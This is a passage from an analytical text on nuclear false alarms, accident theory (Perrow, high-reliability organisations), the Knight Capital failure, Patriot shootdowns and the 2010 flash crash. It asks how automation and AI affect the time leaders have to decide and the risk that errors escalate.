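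Two of the four alarms began with real objects. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile, and in March 1980 one of four Soviet training launches produced an unusual track. Faults inside the American system caused the other two alarms. Those two, a repeat of the second of these, and the two best-known Soviet and Russian cases show how such errors are discovered.

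| Alarm | What failed | What resolved it | How far the response went |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Simulated attack data entered NORAD's live computer | Satellites and radars showed no missiles | Bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and an airborne command post took off |
| June 1980, twice | A faulty chip corrupted messages to command posts | Direct sensor data showed no missiles | Bomber crews started their engines both times |
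| September 1983 | Soviet satellite warning system reported several US missiles | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction | Petrov did not report an attack |
| January 1995 | Russian warning system took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile | Russian leaders held back | Leaders explicitly considered a nuclear response |

### Four alarms and the minutes left

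Accounts of how long the 1979 alarm lasted are hard to reconcile. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, says that after screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that an attack was under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that leaders decided not to retaliate six minutes after forces had reacted, when satellite data did not confirm any missiles. If the six minutes came after the eight, the alarm lasted about 14 minutes, and a land-based missile would still have been about 16 minutes away.

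The error was hard to spot from the screens because the data came from an exercise that simulated a full-scale attack, so officers needed information from outside the computer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that tensions were low at the time, so there was some scepticism from the start.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 looked much less like a real attack. At 2:26 a.m. the screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later they showed more. The command's staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Shortly after the first indication, the duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's command centre received signs of submarine-launched ones.

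Within minutes, all the command posts concluded that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the displays followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD constantly sent test messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip had randomly turned some zeros into 2s. When NORAD recreated the conditions on 6 June to find the fault, the false warnings reappeared and the bomber crews started their engines again.

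The time available was much shorter than in 1979 because the first missiles seemed to come from submarines. Barrett and colleagues give American leaders about three minutes in that case, or effectively none if they wait for data from two types of sensor. Staff could expose the error quickly because Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon already received satellite data and some radar data directly, as well as through NORAD.

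The response continued after the error was known. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but the conference procedure also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. The takeoff was harmless and reversible, but an observer abroad would have seen the aircraft leave and had no way of knowing that the alarm was over.

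Officials disagreed about how serious the 1980 alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to starting a nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and senior leaders would have had to take many more steps. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious", and GAO, the congressional audit agency, later testified that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements are compatible if Hart and Goldwater were referring to launching missiles and GAO to putting forces on alert.

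In 1983, resolving the alarm depended on Petrov, who reported the satellite warning as a malfunction. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to begin with so few missiles. This was a sensible inference about American plans, but he had no proof at the time. In Barrett and colleagues' model, Russian leaders most likely have 11 minutes to decide how to respond to an attack by land-based missiles if they wait for two types of sensor to detect it, and 16 minutes if they act on one. Because of Petrov's report, leaders did not have to spend those minutes on a false alarm.

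The 1995 alarm is the only case Barrett and colleagues know of in which a warning system led an American or Russian leader to explicitly consider an immediate nuclear response. They assume that Russian leaders have effectively no time to decide when a missile seems to come from a submarine, yet in 1995 the leaders decided not to launch. Leaders can let the deadline pass if they doubt the warning or expect enough of their weapons to survive an attack.

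Both countries resolved these alarms, but that is weak evidence of how reliably they would resolve the next one. Five serious alarms without a launch are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of up to 45% that any one such alarm would lead to a launch. Most were also false alarms in fairly calm times. In a crisis, NORAD gave intelligence about Soviet intentions the same weight as satellites or radar, so high tension and one faulty sensor could together produce a high-confidence warning. A crisis can therefore remove one of the two independent checks that exposed earlier errors.

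### Models of accidental launch

In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) model the choice between acting early and waiting by comparing policies of launch on impact, on attack assessment, under attack and on warning. For each policy, they calculate the probabilities of an accidental strike and of being unable to respond to a real attack, either because the warning and command system fails or because the attack destroys part of the forces. The model includes the sensors, communication links, launch authorisation steps and a "very crude" estimate of how many weapons would survive. Waiting for more evidence generally reduces accidental strikes but makes a failure to respond more likely.

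As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that launching on warning carries a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of accidental war, that a deliberate attack is equally likely, and that launching only after impact removes the accidental risk. Waiting for impact would then halve the total risk. But if the opponent concludes that a surprise attack could now succeed, deliberate attacks may become more likely. If their probability more than doubled, waiting would cause more wars than it prevented. A state whose weapons can survive an attack gives its opponent little reason to reach that conclusion, so it can wait more safely.

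Barrett and colleagues added an estimate of how often crises occur to earlier models of unresolved alarms, which let them calculate a yearly probability of war. They also included nuclear terrorism as a possible trigger, because an explosion might look like an attack by the other country, but found that the usual false alarms led to serious warnings far more often.

Barrett and colleagues assume that a US-Russian crisis most likely occurs once in 50 years and lasts between 13 and 30 days, which averages a little over half a day of crisis per year. Yet crises account for about half of the average yearly risk in their main estimate, so a day of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day. If automated forces make most of their extra decisions during crises, a yearly average would greatly understate the danger of those decisions.

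Several of their inputs rest on almost no data. They use a single case, the 1995 rocket, to estimate the chance that leaders would launch after a serious false warning in a calm period. They start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and adding one case without a launch gives an average of one in three. They have no case for crises, so the average there stays at one half. Russian and American leaders have strong reasons to doubt a warning, so these values may be much too high.

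Other assumptions may make the result too low. The model treats false alarms as independent of crises, although in a crisis forces move more and an opponent may interfere with sensors. It also leaves out many ways the system could fail. The false alarm rates come from 1977 to 1983 because NORAD stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. Even those records are incomplete, since before June 1980 NORAD did not count false messages caused by its own equipment. Its spokesmen could only say there might be two or three a year.

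History provides only a weak test of estimates of the risk of accidental nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues note that 37 years without such a war are enough to reject, at 95% confidence, a yearly risk above 8%. Their average estimate of about 2% is consistent with that record, but so is an estimate a thousand times lower.

### Whether AI can buy time

Computers already do much of the work in nuclear warning. Borning (1987) considered them indispensable because nuclear strategies leave so little warning time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that AI might give leaders more time to deliberate by recognising a launch sooner, which could reduce the pressure to respond hastily to a false warning.

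In the formula for a fixed deadline, halving the average time needed to resolve an alarm has the same effect as doubling the time available. On Barrett and colleagues' figures for an apparent submarine attack on the United States, software that did this would cut the share of false alarms still unresolved at the deadline from 40% to 16%.

Software can save time on only some of the steps in checking a warning. In June 1980 a program could have compared the direct sensor data with NORAD's messages in less than a second. After the alarms, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to make this comparison themselves, under most conditions, before alerting bomber crews. But a program would still have to wait for a second kind of sensor, because a radar cannot detect a missile that has not yet come into its view.

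The 1979 alarm suggests a worse problem. Because there have been no large nuclear attacks to learn from, developers would have to train warning software on simulated ones, as the article points out. The false data of 1979 were a simulated attack, so a program trained on similar simulations might have identified them as an attack at once and reported high confidence. Boulanin (2019) warns in the introduction to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* that machine learning may fail badly in situations that differ slightly from its training, but here the danger would be that the false alarm resembled the training too closely.

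Officers must also trust the software to the right degree. An officer in Petrov's position who trusts it too much may accept a false warning, while one who trusts it too little may ignore a correct report that the warning is false, wasting the minutes the software saved. The article predicts too much trust early in a technology's life and too little later, before experience brings expectations into line with performance. In missile warning, slightly too much distrust might even be useful as a safeguard against automation bias.

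Even if the software works, a government or its opponent may use up the time it saves. The government might make its sensors more sensitive, which would produce more alarms. In the submarine example, if alarms became about 2.5 times as frequent, as many would go unresolved as without the software. An opponent could also deploy faster missiles or move its submarines closer. If this halved the time available for a decision, it would cancel the benefit of halving the time needed to resolve an alarm.

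Leaders may face pressure to decide faster in the rest of the conflict too. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that the great powers avoided war with each other during the Cold War's proxy conflicts partly because they had hours to make decisions, and expects AI to shorten that time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race to build advanced AI could leave less time for decisions in a crisis and tempt weaker states to automate nuclear decisions. Both papers are forecasts, and there is little evidence yet of how nuclear forces will use AI. Several nuclear powers have said they will keep people in control of launch decisions.

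AI could also make waiting more dangerous. If it helped an opponent find missile submarines and mobile launchers, a state might no longer expect enough weapons to survive a first strike. The article gives reasons to doubt this will happen soon, since a mobile launcher may have moved by the time a weapon arrives, and tracking submarines would take very large numbers of sensors. Boulanin's collection warns, however, that a state might adopt a more dangerous posture merely because it believed AI could defeat its ability to retaliate. A state can let the whole warning time pass and still respond if it is confident that its submarines would survive. Without that confidence, it may use any minutes saved by software to launch sooner.

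## Tight coupling and accidents without a single large error

In most of the nuclear false alarms, investigators could name the fault, such as a broken chip or simulated data in a live computer. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents have no single cause and become serious because several small failures, each easy to handle by itself, combine.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania gave Perrow the idea. As Scharre describes it, a leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, so no water got through. The reactor shut itself down but stayed hot. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened to release steam and then stuck open. A repair tag covered the light for the closed valve, and the light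 for the relief valve was faulty.

All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after 2 hours and 20 minutes. Meanwhile, they followed their training, which made things worse, and over half of the core melted. Perrow adds in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* that three of the four failures had happened before, and that the operators could easily have dealt with any one of the four alone. "The system caused the accident, not the operators," he wrote in the book, as quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019).

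### Coupling and complexity

Perrow classified systems on two scales, one of which is *coupling*, the amount of slack between steps. In a tightly coupled system, operators can't delay a step, change the order of steps or reach the goal in another way. They have few spare supplies, machines or people, and only the buffers and substitutes that designers planned in advance. In a loosely coupled system, such as a university, work can wait and people can improvise. A colleague can stand in for an absent teacher, and a dean can retract a mistaken decision.

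The other scale runs from *linear* to *complex* interactions. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, a failure affects the next step in a way that everyone can see. In a complex system, a failure can affect parts that seem to have nothing to do with it. Perrow lists these marks:

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Position of parts | Far apart | Close together |
| Connections | Each serves one purpose | One part serves several others |
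| Subsystems | Separate | Interconnected |
| Feedback loops | Few | Many |
| Controls | Separate, with one purpose each | Many, and they affect each other |
| Substitutes | Easy to find | Limited |
| Information about the system's state | Direct | Indirect |
| Operators' understanding | Extensive | Limited |

The two scales give four combinations:

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, military early warning |
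| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms, "military adventures" |

In a *system accident*, small failures interact in ways that nobody foresaw. Perrow expected these accidents mainly in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity keeps operators from understanding what is happening, and tight coupling lets the trouble spread before they work it out. He held that designers can't eliminate such accidents, because nothing people build is perfect and nobody can foresee every combination of failures. Safeguards don't remove the problem, since they can also fail and interact with other parts. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are an inescapable property of the system, although they may be very rare.

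He concluded that people should abandon, scale back or completely redesign the systems that could kill hundreds at once. He also thought that running these systems creates two needs an organisation can hardly meet together. Tight coupling calls for central control because there is no time for discussion, but complexity calls for leaving decisions to the people closest to the trouble, because only they can make sense of it.

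Military early warning is in the most dangerous group. Military adventures, presumably campaigns abroad, are complex but loosely coupled, because a commander can usually delay an attack, choose another route or use a different unit. Automation could move parts of a campaign into the same group as early warning by linking sensors, databases and weapons so closely that one step triggers the next.

### What a lower error rate can prevent

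Greater accuracy helps more against accidents that require small failures to coincide than against those caused by single errors. Suppose a headquarters connects 100 programs, each of which is faulty 1% of the time. If one in 1,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs would cause an accident when both programs are faulty at once, there are about five dangerous pairs. The chance that both programs in any of these pairs are faulty at a given moment is about 5 × 0.01², or 0.05%. If each program is faulty a tenth as often, this chance falls a hundredfold.

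However, connecting more programs raises the risk just as steeply. With 1,000 programs there are 499,500 pairs, about 500 of them dangerous, and the chance is back at 0.05% despite the tenfold gain in reliability. So a tenfold fall in the error rate makes up for ten times as many programs, just as it makes up for ten times as many decisions in the case of single errors. This assumes that faults are independent and that the proportion of dangerous pairs stays the same.

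Some accidents happen even though every part works as specified, and a lower error rate would not prevent them. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac et al., 2009) gives the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during the descent, the movement produced brief false signals, which engineers considered normal. The programmers had been told to assume that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. The legs, engines and software all met their requirements, but the designers had not considered how the legs and software would affect each other.

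If one in 1,000 pairs of the headquarters' programs had a hidden conflict of this type, 100 programs would have about five conflicts and 1,000 programs about 500, however reliable each program was. Testing programs one at a time wouldn't find these conflicts. Testing every pair might, but conflicts could also involve three programs, and 1,000 programs form about 166 million groups of three.

Scharre mentions that eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers and nearly crashed when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The designers knew about the date line, but their tests had not revealed what crossing it would do to the software.

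### Fast systems with slack and slow systems without it

A system can be fast without being tightly coupled, because it can still have slack. During the Kosovo air campaign in 1999, an American crew launched a missile at the reported position of a Serbian radar and steered it by a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field. The crew had slack even in those last seconds because they had a live picture, a way to steer and a harmless place to aim for.

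Air traffic control also has a lot of slack, even though aircraft move fast. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that they can correct a mistake before two aircraft collide. Perrow says the system was more tightly coupled before separation rules and narrow air routes became technically possible.

Perrow counts dams as tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a failure once it begins, even though a dam can hold water for decades without anything happening quickly. When the Teton Dam in Idaho failed, people downstream had a few hours' warning and only a few died, but that wasn't enough time to save the dam.

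In the formula for uncorrected errors, tempo determines N, the number of decisions, and coupling largely determines k, the number of checks possible before a decision becomes irreversible. An automated system can raise N without lowering k. If a system makes 2,000 decisions a day and holds each one for an hour before it takes effect, it still completes 2,000 a day, with about 83 waiting at any moment. An hour's delay is usually acceptable for a target list but not for a missile interception.

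### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Perrow suggested global financial markets as a recent addition to the list of risky systems. One of the best-documented failures in those markets happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), and Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

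The failure goes back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the company's servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into many smaller ones, and a counter stopped it once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The untested change did no harm as long as nobody used Power Peg.

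In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the *flag*, or switch, that had once turned Power Peg on. Staff installed the code over several days, starting on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

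On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent 97 automatic e-mails with the message "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When customers' orders arrived with the flag switched on, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and so kept sending more orders.

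Knight's staff could see unexplained positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. But the monitoring tool had no automatic alarms, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure telling its engineers when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They looked for the cause while the system kept trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made those servers run Power Peg too, although undoing the latest change is usually a sensible response to a software fault.

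In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it mostly did not own. It lost more than $460 million. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

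The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. If the positions grew evenly, they passed $2 million in about one second. An automatic stop at the limit could therefore have prevented almost all of the loss, though no person could have reacted in time. The main danger was software that nobody could sensibly interrupt, and the speed of the market increased that danger.

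Perrow would probably have classed this as a preventable accident, perhaps one in which the deadline for the new programme also played a part. He reserves the term "system accident" for accidents in which nobody did anything seriously wrong, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted this failure and listed many missing controls. The classification is debatable, because the failure does resemble a system accident in other ways. The old code, the moved counter, the reused flag and the missed server each did little harm separately, and the engineers' misunderstanding made things worse.

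Still, the error rate per decision would have given little warning. The router handled at least 1% of US share trading, so it presumably had a good record until that morning. It then faced a condition that had not come up in its earlier trading.

Knight also had a warning before its accident. In October 2011 it used test data for a weekend exercise, and the following Monday one trading desk mistakenly kept using the data to quote live prices, which cost the company nearly $7.5 million. The mistake closely resembled NORAD's in 1979. Knight fixed the system concerned but did not ask whether other systems could also send faulty orders. Fixing only the system that failed is a common way to learn from an accident, but it doesn't help much if the next accident involves a different combination of failures.

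### Small failures in military systems

Scharre applies the theory to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. After a battery shot down the British Tornado, Patriot crews kept their systems on standby to prevent automatic firing. Just over a week later, a battery displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready", as one would for a real missile, but it was in automatic mode, so it fired. The Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 nearby, and investigators never established why.

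Keeping the system on standby and preparing for an incoming missile were both reasonable precautions. The operator either didn't know about the automatic mode or forgot about it under pressure. A more accurate radar picture might have prevented this accident, but another could begin with a different problem.

A day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, though nobody died. Forces on the same side had briefly fought each other because each system or crew responded to what it detected.

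People can produce such accidents without much automation. In 1994 two US fighters shot down two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials over northern Iraq. According to Perrow's summary of a study by Scott Snook, the weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and there had been no enemy action in the area for a year. The fighter pilots called the helicopters by radio and flew past them once before firing. Snook attributes the shootdown to many small mistakes, wrong assumptions and mismatches between organisations. One flight in more than 1,000 had gone wrong. Supporters of automation can reasonably reply that a system able to recognise friendly helicopters would have prevented the shootdown.

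Scharre regards a human in the loop as a way to loosen coupling. Like a circuit breaker, a person who approves each shot separates it from the next, so a fault can't turn into a long series of wrong attacks. The Patriot crews made mistakes, but they stopped their systems after each shootdown. So even a reviewer who catches no errors beforehand may be useful, because they may still halt the system after the first wrong attack. But they have to learn about the attack quickly enough, and a staff that approves 100 strikes an hour may learn too late.

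His claim that accidents are inevitable in complex military systems is harder to establish. The Patriot's poor identification equipment was a known defect, and he notes that the Army has since corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. The shootdowns therefore seem partly preventable, like the accident at Knight Capital.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Some researchers were less pessimistic than Perrow. Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* traces their work to a Berkeley group around Todd La Porte, which studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including air traffic control and two US aircraft carriers. The researchers credited the good records to habits such as constantly looking for signs of failure, distrusting simple explanations and letting the most experienced person decide in an emergency. On a carrier, even the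 lowest-ranking sailor can stop a landing.

Leveson and colleagues object that these researchers selected organisations for their good records, so the researchers can't tell whether the habits caused the records. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, question the definition of high reliability. Karlene Roberts, one of the researchers they criticise, counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. If a catastrophe is possible in any second, an organisation has 10,000 chances to fail in less than three hours, so nearly every organisation would qualify.

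Both papers also argue that the organisations were not tightly coupled. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send an aircraft elsewhere, and cancelling a landing leaves everyone safe. In war, the carrier also has to keep to the campaign's plans, including its pace. Stopping can also be dangerous in itself. At busy airports, some pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. In automated conflict, a rule that anyone may stop an attack works well where stopping is harmless, but less well for a ship's defence against missiles.

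La Porte and a colleague also reported that people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about their work, which changed slowly. A staff that uses language models is in a very different position, because the models change often and nobody fully understands why they give a particular answer. Some of the organisations' habits may still be useful, such as looking for small signs of failure. Knight Capital received 97 such signs, and looking for them would have helped it a great deal.

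The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of US nuclear forces. These forces had strong reasons to be safe, so frequent near-accidents there would count heavily against high-reliability theory. Sagan searched formerly classified archives and found a series of close calls that outsiders had not known about. Perrow reports that Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate in light of these cases.

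Sagan put more weight on organisational interests than Perrow had. In *Limits of safety*, a conference abstract, he explains that parochial interests limit what the forces learn from accidents and near-accidents. He also expected new nuclear states to face greater risks. His conclusion was more balanced than that of some readers. In a passage that Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan wrote that the forces had done worse than people knew, but had still had "more success than we should have reasonably expected".

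The nuclear record is consistent with both theories. Leveson and colleagues point out that the same near misses could be evidence that the United States was lucky or that its defences worked well. When they wrote, there had been no accidental nuclear detonation in over 60 years, but by the 3/n rule, 60 years without one are compatible with a yearly risk of up to 5%.

### Safeguards that add danger

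Sagan's most useful argument for automated conflict concerns redundancy, the practice of adding backups in case one part fails. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, but he argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards might produce less security. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists three ways redundancy can reduce security. One fault may defeat several backups at once (a common-cause failure), people may do less because they count on others, or they may take greater risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supported two of these mechanisms, though it modelled a simplified security system, not a real one.

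Safeguards can also cause accidents. In 1966, according to Dulac and colleagues, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and the core partly melted. The NORAD test messages behind the false alarms of June 1980 were also a safeguard. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger partly because it trusted a backup seal, which failed along with the main one. Without the backup, NASA might have stopped the launch.

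The earlier formula left out this risk. The system that makes 2,000 decisions a day has a 0.2% error rate and checks that each catch 80% of errors. If each check also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of turning a correct decision into a dangerous one, for example by overwriting a record that another program relies on, every check adds about 0.02 dangerous errors a day.

| Checks | Errors that get through | Errors that the checks add | Total per day |
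|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.04 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.06 | 0.092 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.08 | 0.086 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.101 |

The fourth check barely helps, and the fifth makes the system worse. The fault rate of 1 in 100,000 is invented, and a lower rate would raise the best number of checks. But common causes only limit the benefit of extra checks, whereas checks that introduce their own errors can do net harm.

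Leveson and colleagues agree that redundancy protects against random part failures but does little against design mistakes. But they think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered hardly any other remedy. Engineers can also remove the hazard, simplify the design or put distance between the parts, and these measures often reduce complexity. Dulac and colleagues add that designers can limit an accident's effects without foreseeing every cause, as they do by putting lifeboats on ships.

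### Whether the categories predict accidents

Leveson and colleagues also doubt Perrow's classification. He gave vague definitions and put whole industries in one place on his chart, although designs within an industry differ. He classified space missions as tightly coupled, for example, but spacecraft designs are very conservative and loosely coupled. Nuclear weapons and commercial aircraft, which he also counted as complex and tightly coupled, have had few accidents, while oil refineries and mines have had many. They conclude that his categories don't match historical accident rates.

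Perrow had admitted part of this problem in a footnote. He might have judged a system's complexity and coupling partly by how often it had system accidents, which would make the theory circular. He wrote that someone would have to test the scheme on other systems with more rigorous data.

Comparing accident rates is not a fair test of Perrow's prediction either. He predicted more system accidents, which he considered far rarer than accidents from a single failed part. A mine with 100 accidents a year, none of them system accidents, and an airline with two, both system accidents, would fit his prediction. A fair test would classify designs before anyone looked at their accident records, and would count system accidents separately, using a definition that two investigators would apply the same way. Leveson and colleagues similarly recommend classifying systems by their actual design features.

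For each link between two programs in their own systems, armed forces could record how long an operator can hold the result, whether another route exists and which databases both programs use. They could then check whether the links with the least slack cause the most trouble in exercises.

If Leveson and colleagues are right, coupling is mostly a design choice, usually made for efficiency, and armed forces could choose looser coupling. But no designer has authority over both sides of a conflict, and opponents don't let each other test how their software will interact.

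## Automated sides that react to each other

A mistaken attack escalates a conflict only if the other side responds. Britain did not retaliate when it lost a Tornado to such an error in 2003, but if the aircraft had belonged to a hostile state whose missile batteries returned fire automatically, the same error might have led to dozens of hostile acts.

The *cascade ratio*, R, is the average number of further hostile acts that one hostile act provokes. If R is 0.5, two acts provoke one reply on average. The earlier formula counts the errors that pass the point of no return, and R describes how much violence follows from each.

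### Adding up the replies

Each hostile act provokes R further acts on average, so an error that causes one act leads to R acts in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the rounds shrink, and the average total, including the first act, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

| Cascade ratio R | Hostile acts per error | Fall in error rate needed to match R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
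| 0.5 | 2 | none |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2.5-fold |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5-fold |
| 0.95 | 20 | 10-fold |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50-fold |

Raising R from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the number of hostile acts per error by five, which cancels a fivefold fall in the error rate. In the earlier comparison, the staff let through 0.08 errors a day and the automated system with three checks let through 0.032. If R is 0.5 for the staff, their errors lead to 0.16 hostile acts a day, and the system leads to fewer only if its R is below 0.8. A faster system may well have a higher R, because an opponent who has only seconds to respond can't ask whether the attack was a mistake.

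If R is above 1, each round is larger than the last. At an R of 1.5, the number of hostile acts per round grows a hundredfold in about 11 rounds, which takes 11 days at one round a day and 11 minutes at one round a minute. At the faster pace, a leader who needed half an hour to understand what was happening would be 30 rounds too late, and the formula gives nearly 200,000 acts per round by then. Real forces would run out of weapons or targets long before that. If the error rate fell tenfold, such exchanges would start a tenth as often, but each one would grow just as fast.

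R is an average, and some acts provoke no reply even when R is high. If the number of replies varies at random around an average of 1.5 (a Poisson distribution), an exchange that begins with one act dies out by itself about 42% of the time. If three mistakes each started a separate exchange, all three would die out about 7% of the time. A few incidents that ended quietly are therefore weak evidence that R is below 1.

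Greater accuracy does not necessarily lower R. A program that detects an attack and fires back has identified the attack correctly, so every reply after the first error may be a correct decision. Suppose an opponent notices 60% of hostile acts and answers 80% of those it notices. R is then 0.48, and each error leads to about 1.9 hostile acts in total, including the error itself. If better sensors let the opponent notice 95%, R rises to 0.76 and the total to 4.2. Better analysis could also help the opponent recognise an attack as a mistake. If it recognised half of the acts it noticed as mistakes and did not respond to them, R would fall to 0.38 and the total to 1.6.

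But a government often has little reason to believe that a deadly act was a mistake. The Forge, an Australian Defence website, describes Iran's reaction after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The US government insisted that it was an accident, but Iranian leaders called it deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

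Stock markets offer a detailed record of automated systems reacting to one another. The crash of 6 May 2010 involved many firms whose programs mostly worked as intended, whereas the failure at Knight Capital began with one firm's faulty installation. According to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (the futures market regulator), the main US share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the report's executive summary, which gives the times of some events to the second.

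Worries about European government debt had made traders nervous. By 2:30 p.m., the value of waiting orders to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had fallen 55% since the morning. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. Its program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same number by the company, done partly by hand and partly by programs that also considered price and time, had taken more than five hours.

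Some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much at any time. When these programs had accumulated about 3,300 contracts, they began selling them. Their trading increased the total volume, which led the mutual fund company's program to sell faster. The contract's price fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41.

The fast traders then bought and resold contracts mostly among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The report calls this a "hot-potato" effect. In that time the price fell another 1.7%, and waiting orders to buy shrank to less than 1% of their morning level. The high volume made the market look busy even though there were hardly any buyers left.

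At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter new orders that the exchange would match against waiting orders to sell, according to FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee*. Selling pressure eased and buyers returned, and when trading resumed the price stabilised and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with starting the recovery. It owns the exchange and so has an interest in saying this, but the regulators' timeline fits its account. The mutual fund company's program went on selling until 2:51, while prices were rising, so the pause interrupted the reaction between the programs without removing the original cause.

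The pause did not stop a second crisis in individual shares. Many firms' programs had halted automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data and assess the firm's risk. Each halt was a sensible precaution, but many firms then offered to buy less or withdrew, leaving no buyers at a normal price for some sell orders. Those orders were filled by placeholder offers that firms had never expected anyone to accept, and some shares sold for a penny. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 prices.

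In a survey that June, over 80% of US retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides on a study that used detailed trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded as they had on the three days before. This is compatible with the regulators' account, because a program can behave as usual and still make an unusual situation worse.

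### Where the comparison with war fails

All E-Mini traders used the same exchange, which could stop them all at once. A state that paused its own forces for five seconds could not be sure that its opponent would do the same, and the opponent might use the time to attack. States also cannot undo a missile strike the way the exchanges could cancel trades after the market closed.

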